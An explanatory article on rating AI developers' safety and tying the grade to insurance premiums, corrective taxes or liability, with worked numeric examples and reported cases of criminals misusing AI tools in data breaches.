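# Safety Ratings for AI Developers as a Way to Price External Harm

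## What a safety rating for AI developers is

A safety rating for an AI developer is a grade of how much harm its systems are likely to do to outsiders, or of how well the developer manages that risk. A rater gathers the evidence and issues the grade, publicly or confidentially. In the full version of the idea, a developer with a poor grade pays more through an insurance premium, a fee or a tax, and so bears some of the risk it now passes on to other people. The idea comes from a family of proposals, with no single founding paper. As of late 2026, only parts of it exist: public scorecards, evaluators whom developers pay, and the first laws for licensing private checkers. No developer yet pays a charge that depends on its safety grade.

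### Harm to people outside the contract

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a series of break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment to keep it private. The attackers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find and take over weak systems faster. They copied more than a terabyte of files from one technology provider, including details of millions of payment cards and hundreds of thousands of national ID numbers, and posted the files on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. They also reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

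The cardholders and passengers had no part in any deal with Anthropic. Economists call a cost to such people an externality. In the case of AI, external harm is harm that the developer does not pay for and that falls on people other than the developer and its customers. Anthropic bore some costs in disrupting the operations, strengthening its safeguards and sharing intelligence with the authorities. But the victims bear the costs of the fraud on the stolen cards and the clean-up at the airline unless a court makes someone else pay. The customer on record can also be a victim, as in one case where attackers spent about three weeks using an AI access key they had stolen from a target's software vendor.

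Criminals stole customer databases before they had AI, so only some of this damage counts against the model. The part that counts is the extra harm an attacker does with AI compared to without it. Anthropic calls this uplift and tries to estimate it, but it is much harder to establish than the number of stolen records.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat AI risk as a market failure: firms do not measure and reduce their own costs from AI, and they do not price its effects on others. Their formula for what an AI investment is worth to a firm makes it easy to see where outsiders drop out:

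RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average return the firm expects, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns, and λ is how much the firm dislikes uncertainty. E(X) covers private returns and leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm expects $100 million from releasing a model, that σ(X) is $40 million and that λ is 0.5. The release is worth $80 million to the firm, even if it will also do $120 million of expected damage to outsiders. A safeguard that costs $10 million and cuts the expected damage to $30 million would spare outsiders $90 million but leave the firm $10 million worse off.

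Competition makes the safeguard even harder to justify. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, describes a collective-action problem in which a developer that slows down to invest in safety directly disadvantages itself against competitors, while the benefit goes to society at large.

### Who can see the risk

A developer can watch its own systems in use. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that its automated safeguards and investigators had found. Outsiders see what the developer decides to publish, and Anthropic describes the cases it publishes as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse.

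Journalists and security firms also bring some cases to light. Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026) describes how attackers used Cursor, a coding assistant, to help break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms. It draws on data Reuters reviewed and on reports by two security firms, Gambit Security and CloudSek. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tally, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026. The reports name the model in only 119 of these attacks, and only 57 of the attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers.

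Nobody could rank developers fairly on that record. A company that searches for misuse and publishes what it finds will appear worse than one that doesn't search, and a raw count doesn't adjust for how many people use each model.

Customers are not much better placed. A firm that buys access to a model can test whether it writes good code, but cannot observe whether the same model helps a stranger rob an airline. The firm also has little reason to find out, since someone else would bear the loss. Developers can directly reassure customers who worry about their own losses, with promises that airline passengers do not get. Tomei and colleagues note that AI service providers have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep sales up.

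Economists call this kind of gap, where the seller knows more than everyone else, information asymmetry. Tomei and colleagues build it into their formula by letting an investor's dislike of uncertainty vary with the size of the gap, I:

λ(I) = λ₀·e^(s·I)

Here λ₀ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty when nothing is hidden, and s is the strength and direction of secrecy's effect on it. With s at 0.5 and a gap of 1, investors act about 65% more cautiously than they would with full information; with s at −0.5, they act about 39% less cautiously. So secrecy can leave a sound project with too little money or a reckless one with too much. The equation is an assumption that has not been fitted to data, and it concerns what investors stand to lose. One useful implication is that more disclosure need not push capital towards safety, because if secrecy had been frightening investors off, disclosure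 would bring them back.

Full disclosure would not close the gap either, because the developer's own view is partial. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which makes the case for outside auditors, argues that internal testing tends to fall short because developers have a limited grasp of their systems' external risks, and because their pursuit of speed and market position conflicts with deciding whether a system is too risky to release.

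### Evidence, grade, price, conduct

Any scheme for pricing external harm needs four steps: someone gathers evidence about a developer's risk, a rater turns the evidence into a grade, the grade sets a price, and the price changes what the developer does. Commercial property insurance has all four. Tomei and colleagues recount that insurers raised premiums on buildings in disaster-prone areas, and owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to negotiate better rates.

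For AI developers, the evidence link is the most advanced. Developers already commission outside tests of particular capabilities and safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) names three of the testers: METR (dangerous capabilities), Apollo Research (scheming and deception), and Irregular (cyberattack skills). Where this link is missing, a rater can only grade what a developer writes about itself, so careful writing will raise a developer's score more than careful engineering.

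Insurance underwriters and tax officials need a grade because they cannot set a price from a long technical evaluation. Tomei and colleagues therefore want standard disclosures that reduce a complicated area of risk to one or a few metrics, though they accept that these will miss some of the complexity. They cite as a warning ESG investing, in which funds choose companies on environmental, social and governance criteria. Inconsistent ESG metrics made firms hard to compare and encouraged superficial compliance.

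A safety grade with no charge attached only provides information. It may embarrass a developer or help it win a contract, but the firm in the invented example still loses $10 million by adding the safeguard. If the firm must pay a fixed charge equal to the expected damage that remains, the release is worth minus $40 million to the firm without the safeguard and plus $40 million with it, so the firm buys the safeguard.

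Companies can face a price for external harm without a rating scheme. Tomei and colleagues report that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP paid $65 billion in remediation and legal settlements and lost $105 billion of its market value, and that investors then pressed it to disclose its risks more fully. They present the case as a success for investor scrutiny, but it is at least as much a success for the law, which made BP pay for harm to the Gulf of Mexico. The investor pressure came after 4.9 million barrels of oil had spilled.

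Charging developers for risk may not make them safer, even if they all pay. A flat levy raises money, perhaps for victims, but a developer cannot lower it by being safer. A charge may also be too small to notice, or the developer may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the full harm it could cause. And if the grade is a poor measure of risk, the cheapest way for a developer to lower its charge is to improve the grade without reducing the risk.

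Evidence sometimes changes developers' conduct without a financial charge. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that pre-release testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. This supports outside testing, but it is less clear how far the finding applies to fixes that would delay a launch by months.

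### Credit ratings and safety ratings

A safety rating is different from the credit rating Anthropic already has. In June 2026 the Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) rated the company BB+, one notch below investment grade, the band in which conservative lenders can buy. According to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026), Anthropic supplied only revenue, adjusted operating income and a second-quarter forecast, with no free cash flow, so KBRA estimated the missing figures and used a risk score in place of a full financial model.

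Lenders still put a price on Anthropic's credit risk. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that about $4.4 billion of junior debt, which exposed lenders to Anthropic's own credit, yielded about 8.5%. The senior debt, which the chipmaker Broadcom backed, yielded 5.75%. The difference is roughly $120 million a year on $4.4 billion, though part of it compensates junior lenders for being repaid after senior lenders in a default.

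Companies respond to the grade because so much depends on it. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported that bankers for the two companies were pressing for investment-grade ratings by September, which would let the companies sell bonds to insurers and banks. In late November, after Anthropic's stock-market listing, *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (International Business Times, 2026) still reported fears on Wall Street that the company's debt could be junk.

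This arrangement stays roughly honest because lenders risk their own money. When SpaceX issued bonds in the summer of 2026, they traded at wider spreads than their grade implied (鲍, 2026, *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*). A spread is the extra yield that investors demand over safer debt, so investors who knew the grade disagreed with it. Lenders who trust too generous a grade lose money, which gives them a reason to check the next one and to discount that rater's work. This discipline is far from perfect, as the generous ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis showed.

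A safety rating measures the risk that an AI developer will harm others, while a credit rating measures the risk that it will not repay its lenders. That harm affects a credit rating only if it threatens repayment, through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. A safeguard that makes a developer lose profitable but dangerous business could therefore raise its safety rating and lower its credit rating.

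Now suppose a rater grades a developer's safety too generously. The passenger whose records leak is neither a lender nor a customer, and has probably never heard of the rater. She cannot demand a higher yield beforehand or switch to a stricter rater afterwards. The developer is happy with its grade, and its customers have lost nothing. Unless a law or contract puts someone in the lender's position, nobody who relied on the grade loses money when it turns out to be wrong.

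### Ratings, certificates, credits and premiums

Four instruments often go under the name of a rating, and they give a developer quite different reasons to become safer.

| Instrument | What the developer gets | Reward for cutting risk further | For AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded rating | A place on a scale | A better grade, with no money attached unless someone attaches it | Exists, as public scorecards |
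| Pass-or-fail certificate | A yes or a no | None above the pass line | Exists for information security and AI management; safety certificates that bring legal protection are mostly proposals |
| Tradable credit | A permit or surplus that it can sell | A larger surplus to sell | No known market |
| Insurance price | Cover, in return for a premium | A lower premium, if the insurer can observe the change | Some AI cover exists; premiums that follow a safety grade are a proposal |

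Graded ratings come from work on public scorecards. Most of these scorecards assess safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed a six-tier scale with seven criteria and 21 indicators, the individual items used to determine a grade. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave twelve developers percentage scores, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades.

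Certificates are more common, and they are mostly useful to customers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It found no safety framework documentation for ten of them, but only five lacked any documented compliance standard. The usual standards were SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. A buyer about to hand over company data has good reason to ask for these certificates, but they provide little information about what the agent might do to a third party.

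In the literature on private governance, Ball (2025) proposes a more ambitious kind of certificate. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers who opt in, and those developers would then be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces a related idea to Gillian Hadfield, whose "regulatory markets" would make developers pay for oversight by government-licensed private regulators. The rationale it gives for the whole approach is that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies building them, and that rules fixed in advance cannot keep up.

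Ball's certificate gives developers a financial incentive to qualify, since protection from lawsuits is worth a great deal. But a developer just above the certification threshold gains nothing more from the certificate by improving further. In a case like the airline break-in, the passengers might lose their claim against the developer in exchange for whatever extra safety the certificate had produced.

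Tradable credits are the least developed of the four. They are modelled on pollution control, where a government issues a limited number of emission permits and a firm that cuts its emissions cheaply can sell the permits it no longer needs. That works because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. AI has no agreed unit of expected harm, so a government can't yet define how much a permit would allow.

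Insurance is the oldest of the ideas, and Tomei and colleagues put it first among their four market mechanisms, ahead of auditing, procurement standards and investor due diligence. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society, and they list obstacles to insuring AI: the models are opaque, courts have not settled who is liable for what, and many firms depend on the same few models, so one fault could affect many policyholders at once. Even so, an insurer comes closer than anyone else to the lender's position, because it loses its own money when it grades a developer too kindly. It loses money only on harm that the policy covers and that the law makes the developer pay for.

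## How much a developer should pay for the risk it imposes

A Pigouvian charge makes someone pay for the harm they do to outsiders. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the idea to the British economist Arthur Pigou, who used factory smoke as an example in 1920. If a factory has to pay for the damage its smoke does, it will run only when its output is worth more than that damage and its other costs combined.

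The worst harm from AI may come once or never, unlike the steady damage from smoke, so a charge for it has to be based on expected harm. If a developer's systems have a yearly probability p of doing damage H to outsiders, the expected harm is p × H per year. A 0.2% yearly chance of $1 trillion in damage comes to $2 billion a year. H should include only damage that would not have happened without the system.

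### The part that liability misses

A developer that could lose a lawsuit already bears some of this, and a charge for the full $2 billion would bill it twice for that part. But a court can't collect more than the developer owns. If its assets W are smaller than H, liability costs it at most pW a year on average, which leaves a charge of

p × (H − W)

The shortfall comes from the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) showed that an injurer treats a liability larger than its assets as a penalty equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 behaves the same way whether an accident would cost other people $30,000 or $100,000. In one of the paper's examples, an electric utility with $200 million in assets has too much incentive to build a nuclear plant that could do $1 billion of damage, and too little incentive to run it safely.

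*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) applies the problem to AI and gives two reference points for the size of H. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and Covid cost the United States about $16 trillion. A developer with $200 billion could pay for all the harm from a disaster on Katrina's scale, but only 1.25% of the harm from one on Covid's. Suppose, with invented odds, that its systems have a 1% yearly chance of causing the first and a 0.01% chance of causing the second. The expected harms are similar, at $1.25 billion and $1.6 billion, but liability could cover all of the first and only $20 million of the second. The charge would then be $1.58 billion, all of it for the rarer event, about which a rater has less evidence.

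Courts also fail to make a developer pay for some harms it could afford to cover. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, points out that victims may not sue because they cannot trace the harm to its source or have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Airline passengers whose records leak often face both problems. If a developer has a 20% yearly chance of adding $500 million to such losses, and courts would make it pay one time in ten, it bears $10 million of the $100 million in expected yearly harm. The charge should be the other $90 million. Courts could instead multiply damages by ten when they do hold the developer liable, but as the harm grows, the award would soon exceed the developer's assets.

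Shavell concludes that liability should apply in full and that a tax should cover only the harm that liability doesn't. A court can measure damage after it happens, whereas a tax authority has to estimate it in advance. But a tax has an important advantage for catastrophes, because a firm can often pay for expected harm when it couldn't pay for the harm itself. The developer with $200 billion can pay $1.6 billion a year but not $1 trillion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the same point about insurance premiums, which charge for expected losses in advance and spread the payments over time.

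### Why the charge needs a rating

In one of Shavell's models, the tax authority can see how much oil a tanker company ships but not how well it trains its crew, whether it has installed sonar, or whether it hires a pilot boat to guide its ships into port. The company takes none of these precautions because none lowers its tax. A tax on computing power would likewise give AI developers no incentive to take precautions that don't reduce the computing power they use.

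The paper suggests that taxes suit air and water pollution, where a unit of pollutant may do similar harm whoever emits it, and that liability suits most accidents, where danger varies between firms and there are many ways to reduce it. AI risk looks more like accident risk, which strongly favors liability. But developers can't pay for the worst outcomes, so liability alone isn't enough. Someone has to estimate each developer's risk in advance, and a safety rating is one way to do that.

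With an accurate rating, the developer's calculation comes out the same as society's. If p(x) is the probability of an accident after the developer spends x on safety, its total expected cost is

x + p(x)·W + p(x)·(H − W) = x + p(x)·H

The assets cancel out, so a developer with little money has the same reason to be careful as a rich one.

### A $300 million safety measure

A hypothetical developer has $200 billion in assets, and its systems could cause an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. A safety measure that costs $300 million a year would cut the yearly probability of the accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. In this example, the developer cares only about average outcomes and faces strict liability, which means it must pay for an accident however careful it was.

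| | Without the measure | With the measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to outsiders | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Part the developer bears through liability | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Charge for the rest | $1.6 billion | $800 million | $800 million |

The measure costs $300 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so the developer ought to buy it. Under liability alone, the developer declines because the measure would save it only $200 million. An accurate charge raises that saving by $800 million, so the developer buys the measure and gains $700 million after paying for it. A developer with over $300 billion in assets would have bought it without any charge.

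This result depends on strict liability. Under the more common negligence rule, a developer that has taken the care a court expects owes nothing. If courts expected this measure, the developer would buy it even without a charge, because buying it would cost $300 million a year and skipping it would add $400 million a year in expected liability. Shavell's 1986 paper makes the general point that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence. However, courts would have to know which AI safety measures to expect, and victims would still bear the remaining $1 billion of expected harm.

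Limited assets can also encourage spending on safety, because if an accident bankrupts the firm, the money it spent would have gone to the victims anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* credits this point to Beard. The effect is small in the example, because the accident has only a 0.1% chance of happening after the developer buys the measure, so the effective discount on $300 million is $300,000.

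### Noisy grades and broad bands

Liability already accounts for $200 million of the $300 million the developer needs to save. The charge has to supply the other $100 million, which is 12.5% of the $800 million at stake. If the rater credits less than 12.5% of the improvement, the developer declines again.

Random errors in the grade don't necessarily cause this. If the rater sometimes guesses too high and sometimes too low, and the safety measure doesn't affect the errors, the developer still saves $800 million on average. But the saving shrinks if a sensible rater allows for these errors. Suppose two-thirds of the variation in developers' scores is error. The rater's best estimate for any one developer then moves only a third of the way from the industry average towards that developer's own score, so the rater credits about a third of any improvement. The developer expects to save $267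 million and still buys the safety measure. If nine-tenths of the variation is error, it expects to save $80 million and doesn't buy it.

Broad grade bands are worse because they can eliminate the reward for reducing risk. If one band runs from 0.05% to 0.25%, a developer can halve its risk without changing its grade or its charge. Bands can also make the reward too large. Suppose the boundary is at 0.15%, and developers just above it are charged as if their risk were 0.2% and those just below it as if their risk were 0.1%. A developer that moves from 0.16% to 0.14% prevents $200 million of expected harm but saves $840 million in charges and liability, so it would be willing to spend $500 million on a measure worth only $200 million.

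Near such a boundary between grades, a little noise in the rating helps because the developer can't be sure which grade it will get. It buys the $300 million measure if doing so raises its chance of the better grade by at least 12.5 percentage points. A continuous score would be simpler for this purpose, but if the rater's evidence can only separate good developers from bad ones, finer differences in the score would have no basis.

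Limiting the charge to harm that liability doesn't cover also helps. If the rater misses an improvement completely, the developer still has $200 billion of its own at stake, so it will buy any equally effective measure that costs less than $200 million. It would not buy even those if a fixed payment replaced its liability. Shavell describes this danger for the nuclear utility, which may skip inspections and training that don't affect its premium once it is fully insured.

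### Safer practice and less deployment

A developer can reduce expected harm by taking more care, for example by testing a model longer or monitoring its use, or by deploying less. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how those two liability rules affect injurers' behaviour, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the distinction between care and activity in a simple model. Each time a firm engages in its activity, it spends x on care and causes expected harm p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the damage from one. More activity is socially worthwhile until the benefit of one more unit falls to x + p(x)h. A firm that only has to meet a standard of care ignores the harm that remains even when it is careful, so it does too much, stopping only when the benefit falls to x.

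Suppose the product in the example earns $1.1 billion a year after ordinary costs. The safety measure reduces that to $800 million, but $1 billion of expected harm remains, so society would be $200 million better off each year without the product. A law that only required the measure would leave the developer with $600 million after expected liability, so the developer would go ahead. The charge takes another $800 million, so the developer loses $200 million a year and has to shrink the product, find a safer design or withdraw it.

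The charge has to apply to the risk that remains after safety measures. A rebate for each measure would reward care but wouldn't restrain deployment. The rating also has to account for scale. Two developers who manage risk equally well may deserve the same grade, but if one has ten times as many users in the same risky uses, it may impose roughly ten times the expected harm. A grade for management quality therefore has to be multiplied by a measure of use to set the charge.

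### A tax on revenue times misalignment

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, proposed a Pigouvian tax on AI systems with a much simpler formula:

T = R × M

R is the revenue from the system. M is the system's misalignment, or how far its effects depart from what people want, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the proposal, a representative sample of humanity would vote on statements about the future to establish what people want. The tax would range from nothing for a perfectly aligned system to all of the revenue for a completely misaligned one.

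This tax creates some of the right incentives. It grows as the system earns more, and a developer can lower it by improving alignment. But the formula uses revenue as a proxy for the system's impact and omits the probability of an accident, the damage it would cause and the developer's assets. A company that sells advertising copy and one that sells help with virus design would pay the same if they had equal revenue and equal M, though the second could do far more damage. A developer would pay nothing for a model it gives away. A small firm and a large one with the same sales would also pay the same, although the large one could compensate far more victims.

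The worked example shows how loose the connection is. If the developer has $20 billion in revenue, M would have to fall by 0.04 to give it the same $800 million reward for the safety measure, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it would. The measure halves the chance of a rare catastrophe, but it might not affect a survey of how well the system's ordinary effects match people's wishes. The tax also falls on revenue rather than profit, so a firm with a 20% margin would lose all its profit once M reached 0.2, whether or not its system was dangerous.

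Konya and colleagues give T = RM as one example of a formula that is practical to calculate, and they suggest that the rate might rise faster as misalignment gets worse. A steeper rate would still not account for the size and likelihood of the harm. Similarly, according to Faivre and Cen, taxes on unusually high profits can raise money from the firms that gain most from large models, but they don't price any particular harm.

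### Objections to the charge

Some harms may have no acceptable price. Faivre and Cen argue that privacy loss and discrimination may be among them, because a charge suggests that a firm may violate people's rights as long as it pays. They also warn that firms may treat a tax as permission to continue the harm. Deaths raise the same difficulty, and human extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

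One reply is that the charge is meant to prevent accidents, and prevention matters most when money can't repair the damage. Governments already put a value on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide which roads to make safer, without assuming that the sum would compensate a bereaved family. I haven't found a similar argument for harms without limit.

If H is infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite charge. That amounts to a ban, and a government that wants a ban should pass one openly. Konya and colleagues limit their tax to AI short of superintelligence because they can't say what form an infinite tax should take.

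Experts also disagree widely about p. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event from AI at 5%, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula because they are neither annual nor specific to one company. But disagreement on that scale matters because the charge is proportional to p. In the example, raising the estimate from 0.02% to 2% raises the charge from $160 million to $16 billion.

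Whatever method the rater uses to estimate p, a large error may not change the developer's decision about care. Suppose the rater accepts that the safety measure halves the risk but puts the starting risk at 0.025%, an eighth of the true figure. The measure then cuts the charge from $200 million to $100 million, which is just enough for the developer to break even. A much smaller error can change the decision about deployment. The product in the example earns $600 million after the safety measure and liability, so the charge stops it only if the rater puts the remaining risk above 0.075%. The true figure is 0.1%, so an estimate a little over a quarter too low would let the product go ahead. Even a charge that is too low gives the developer some incentive to reduce risk, so a government unsure of p could start with a low one.

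Competitors that don't pay the charge are a harder problem. If the developer withdraws its product, some customers will switch to a competitor that pays no charge and hasn't bought the safety measure. The same amount of use would then carry $2 billion of expected harm instead of $1 billion, so withdrawal makes outsiders safer only if less than half of the use moves. A government can apply the charge wherever customers buy the service, which Faivre and Cen consider harder to escape than a tax on data centres. The charge would not reach foreign sales or state projects, and would do little about models that anyone can download. The government could also refund the proceeds to developers in proportion to their sales. Developers would keep most of the reward for being safer than their competitors, but the charge would no longer do much to restrain deployment.

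Friedman would instead use rivalry within the industry, making other AI firms pay for the damage a bankrupt developer can't cover, in proportion to their own riskiness, so that they have a reason to watch each other. In the example, though, the uncovered damage is $800 billion, and paying for it would take everything owned by four more developers of the same size. The suggested formula for riskiness also uses computing power, model size and revenue, none of which changes when a developer buys the safety measure.

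Finally, a charge on harm leaves out benefits to outsiders. If the product in the example also produced $500 million a year of free medical knowledge, society would gain $300 million from it on net, but the charge would still push it off the market. A separate payment for the benefit would fix this. Cutting the charge in half would also keep the product on sale, but the developer would then spend at most $600 million to halve its risk, when doing so is worth $1 billion. The benefit would be hard to measure, however, because developers would have a reason to exaggerate how much they help outsiders.

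## Ways to attach money to a rating

Someone has to set and collect the ideal charge, and every candidate has a weakness. An insurer has its own money at stake if the grade is wrong, but it charges only for losses it has agreed to cover. A tax office can charge for any harm but loses nothing if the grade is wrong. Governments can also reward a good grade indirectly, through reserve rules, contracts, permits or protection from lawsuits.

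| Instrument | Who sets the price | What a better grade changes | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer | The premium, or whether the developer can get cover | The insurer, which pays covered claims |
| Government insurance | A public fund | The premium | The fund |
| Reserve requirement | A regulator sets the amount and investors set its cost | The amount the developer must hold | Nobody; the developer keeps it |
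| Corrective tax | The legislature | The tax bill | The treasury |
| Tax credit or contract preference | The legislature or the buying agency | The size of the reward | The developer or its customers |
| Tradable credit | The market, under a government cap | How many credits the developer must buy or can sell | Developers with spare credits |
| Liability protection | The legislature | Whether victims can sue | The developer, at the victims' expense |

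### Insurance discounts and conditions of cover

An insurer that trusts a safety rating can offer a discount for a good grade, or it can refuse to cover a developer that lacks a particular safeguard. It needs tools like these because of moral hazard, the tendency of policyholders to take more risk when someone else will pay for the loss. Insurers also limit moral hazard by making the policyholder pay the first part of each loss and by capping the total payout.

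Nuclear power offers the best precedent. Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, inspect the plants it covers and give each one an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Cristian Trout, December 2025) reports that this factor correlates with the government regulator's findings and with a private industry safety index. That suggests the engineers notice real differences between plants, though the different inspectors could share the same blind spots. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the effect of the engineers' findings at up to about 40% of the premium, and reports that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

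Their July 2026 blueprint for insuring AI agents would price a policy like this:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms are the cost of an average incident, the chance of an incident per unit of use, and the amount of use. Together they give the expected loss. A safety grade would affect the system term, which is lower for agents with better safeguards. The sector term is higher for riskier work such as finance. The accumulation term accounts for failures that hit many policyholders at once.

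Suppose, with invented figures, that incidents cost $500,000 on average and happen once per million tasks, and that an agent does 10 million tasks a year. The expected annual loss is $5 million. With a sector factor of 1.5, an accumulation factor of 1.2 and a 10% profit margin, the premium is $10 million. If strong safeguards cut the system factor from 1 to 0.8, the premium falls to $8 million.

Insurers have little claims history to put into this formula, so Trout and colleagues would use test results instead. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how badly it can fail, would give an upper bound on severity, and tests under normal conditions would give the probability. Under the blueprint, insurers would still rely on tests after claims data build up, because the length of the tasks that agents can finish alone doubles about every four months, and past claims would come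 from less capable systems.

The discounts would matter little to a frontier developer, though, because the policies are small. Trout's 2025 paper estimates that a few specialist insurers might cover catastrophic AI harm up to a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of 6–10% of the policy limit, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber cover. On a $300 million policy at 10%, the premium is $30 million, so a 40% difference is worth $12 million a year. The hypothetical developer in the last section needed to save $300 million a year to justify its safety measure, but saved only $200 million in liability. The discount raises the total to about $212 million, so the developer still wouldn't adopt the measure.

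Making the safety measure a condition of insurance can work where the discount fails. If the law requires developers to carry insurance, and no insurer will cover this developer without the measure, the developer must spend the $300 million or give up a product that earns $1.1 billion. Cyber insurers already refuse some customers who don't use multi-factor authentication, and AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an AI system reads. But a condition, like a pass-or-fail certificate, gives developers no reward for doing more than it requires.

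### Whether insurers can tell safe developers from dangerous ones

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study cyber insurance, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes firms safer. Cyber insurers have struggled to price the risk of individual companies, and AI changes at least as fast as hacking does. Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that even a crude premium based on a company's size, sector and scale of deployment rises as the company deploys more. Insurance could therefore slow a race between developers without measuring how careful each one is.

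This is a reasonable defence of insurance, but it leaves little use for a safety rating. An insurer that prices on size and sector doesn't need a grade, and a developer can't lower such a premium by taking more care. Trout also argues that a government agency would find it just as hard to price individual developers' risk, since most of the expertise is in the industry. That is probably true, and it is as much an objection to a graded tax as to graded insurance.

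Cyber insurance has a better record than the sceptics suggest, but the record is hard to interpret. Trout and colleagues report that the best quartile of cyber insurers paid out an average of 29% of their premiums in claims. The gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. They conclude that careful insurers reduce losses, but an insurer could also get these results by picking customers who were already safe. The same problem affects a German survey they cite, in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy.

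Nuclear insurers priced the average risk well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest government study at the time had estimated once in 20,000, and a 1992 review of the accident record found the insurers' estimate much closer to the actual rate. Insurers do far worse with risks they haven't thought of. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, most US commercial policies covered terrorism at no extra charge, and the attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion.

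Trout (2025) argues that, despite moral hazard, insurance is most likely to reduce harm where firms would have little incentive to be careful without it. Frontier developers fit that description because they may be judgment-proof, are racing for market share, and tend to have optimistic founders. Studies of pollution insurance support the argument. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms more careless, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have made them safer.

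The insurer also needs a reason to work on preventing losses. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers do more to prevent losses than general insurers do, and so do mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders. Competition can weaken the incentive, because a rival can offer a lower premium to a customer the insurer has helped make safer.

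An insurer can sometimes reduce claims more cheaply by hiring a lawyer than by hiring a safety engineer. Trout describes cyber insurers who sent in lawyers after an attack. The lawyers kept forensic firms from sharing their findings with the policyholder, for fear of creating evidence of negligence. The insurer may pay less as a result, but the policyholder learns nothing from the attack. Trout proposes disclosure laws, as well as strict liability for catastrophes so that insurers can't save money by arguing over fault.

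Trout would also require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Developers could not buy it from a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google and Microsoft already have captives, and a premium paid to one stays within the group. Ordinary insurers would probably not sell that much cover, so the developers would have to form a mutual insurer, or the government would have to push insurers into a joint pool. If the mutual charged 10% of the limit, a 40% difference would be worth $80 million a year. The hypothetical developer would then save $280 million, which is nearly enough to pay for the safety measure.

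A mutual would have better access to engineers who understand the risk, and its members would lose money if any member caused a disaster. But under negligence law, the mutual would also have a reason to keep industry standards low, because courts judge a firm partly by what its peers do. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he finished this research before joining.

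### What AI insurance covers in 2026

A few insurers sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million, but many others are removing AI from their ordinary policies. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved over 80% of such exclusions. Older policies often don't mention AI, so policyholders may not learn whether they're covered until a court decides.

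*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked 55 kinds of AI threat against 26 insurance products and exclusion clauses. It found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers offered cover in 243, left the matter unclear in 127 and excluded the threat in 91. The 243 is an upper bound because it is based on what insurers advertise, not on contracts or claims paid. The threats most often covered include false output, copyright infringement and leaks of sensitive information. An exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley applied to 39 of the 55 threats.

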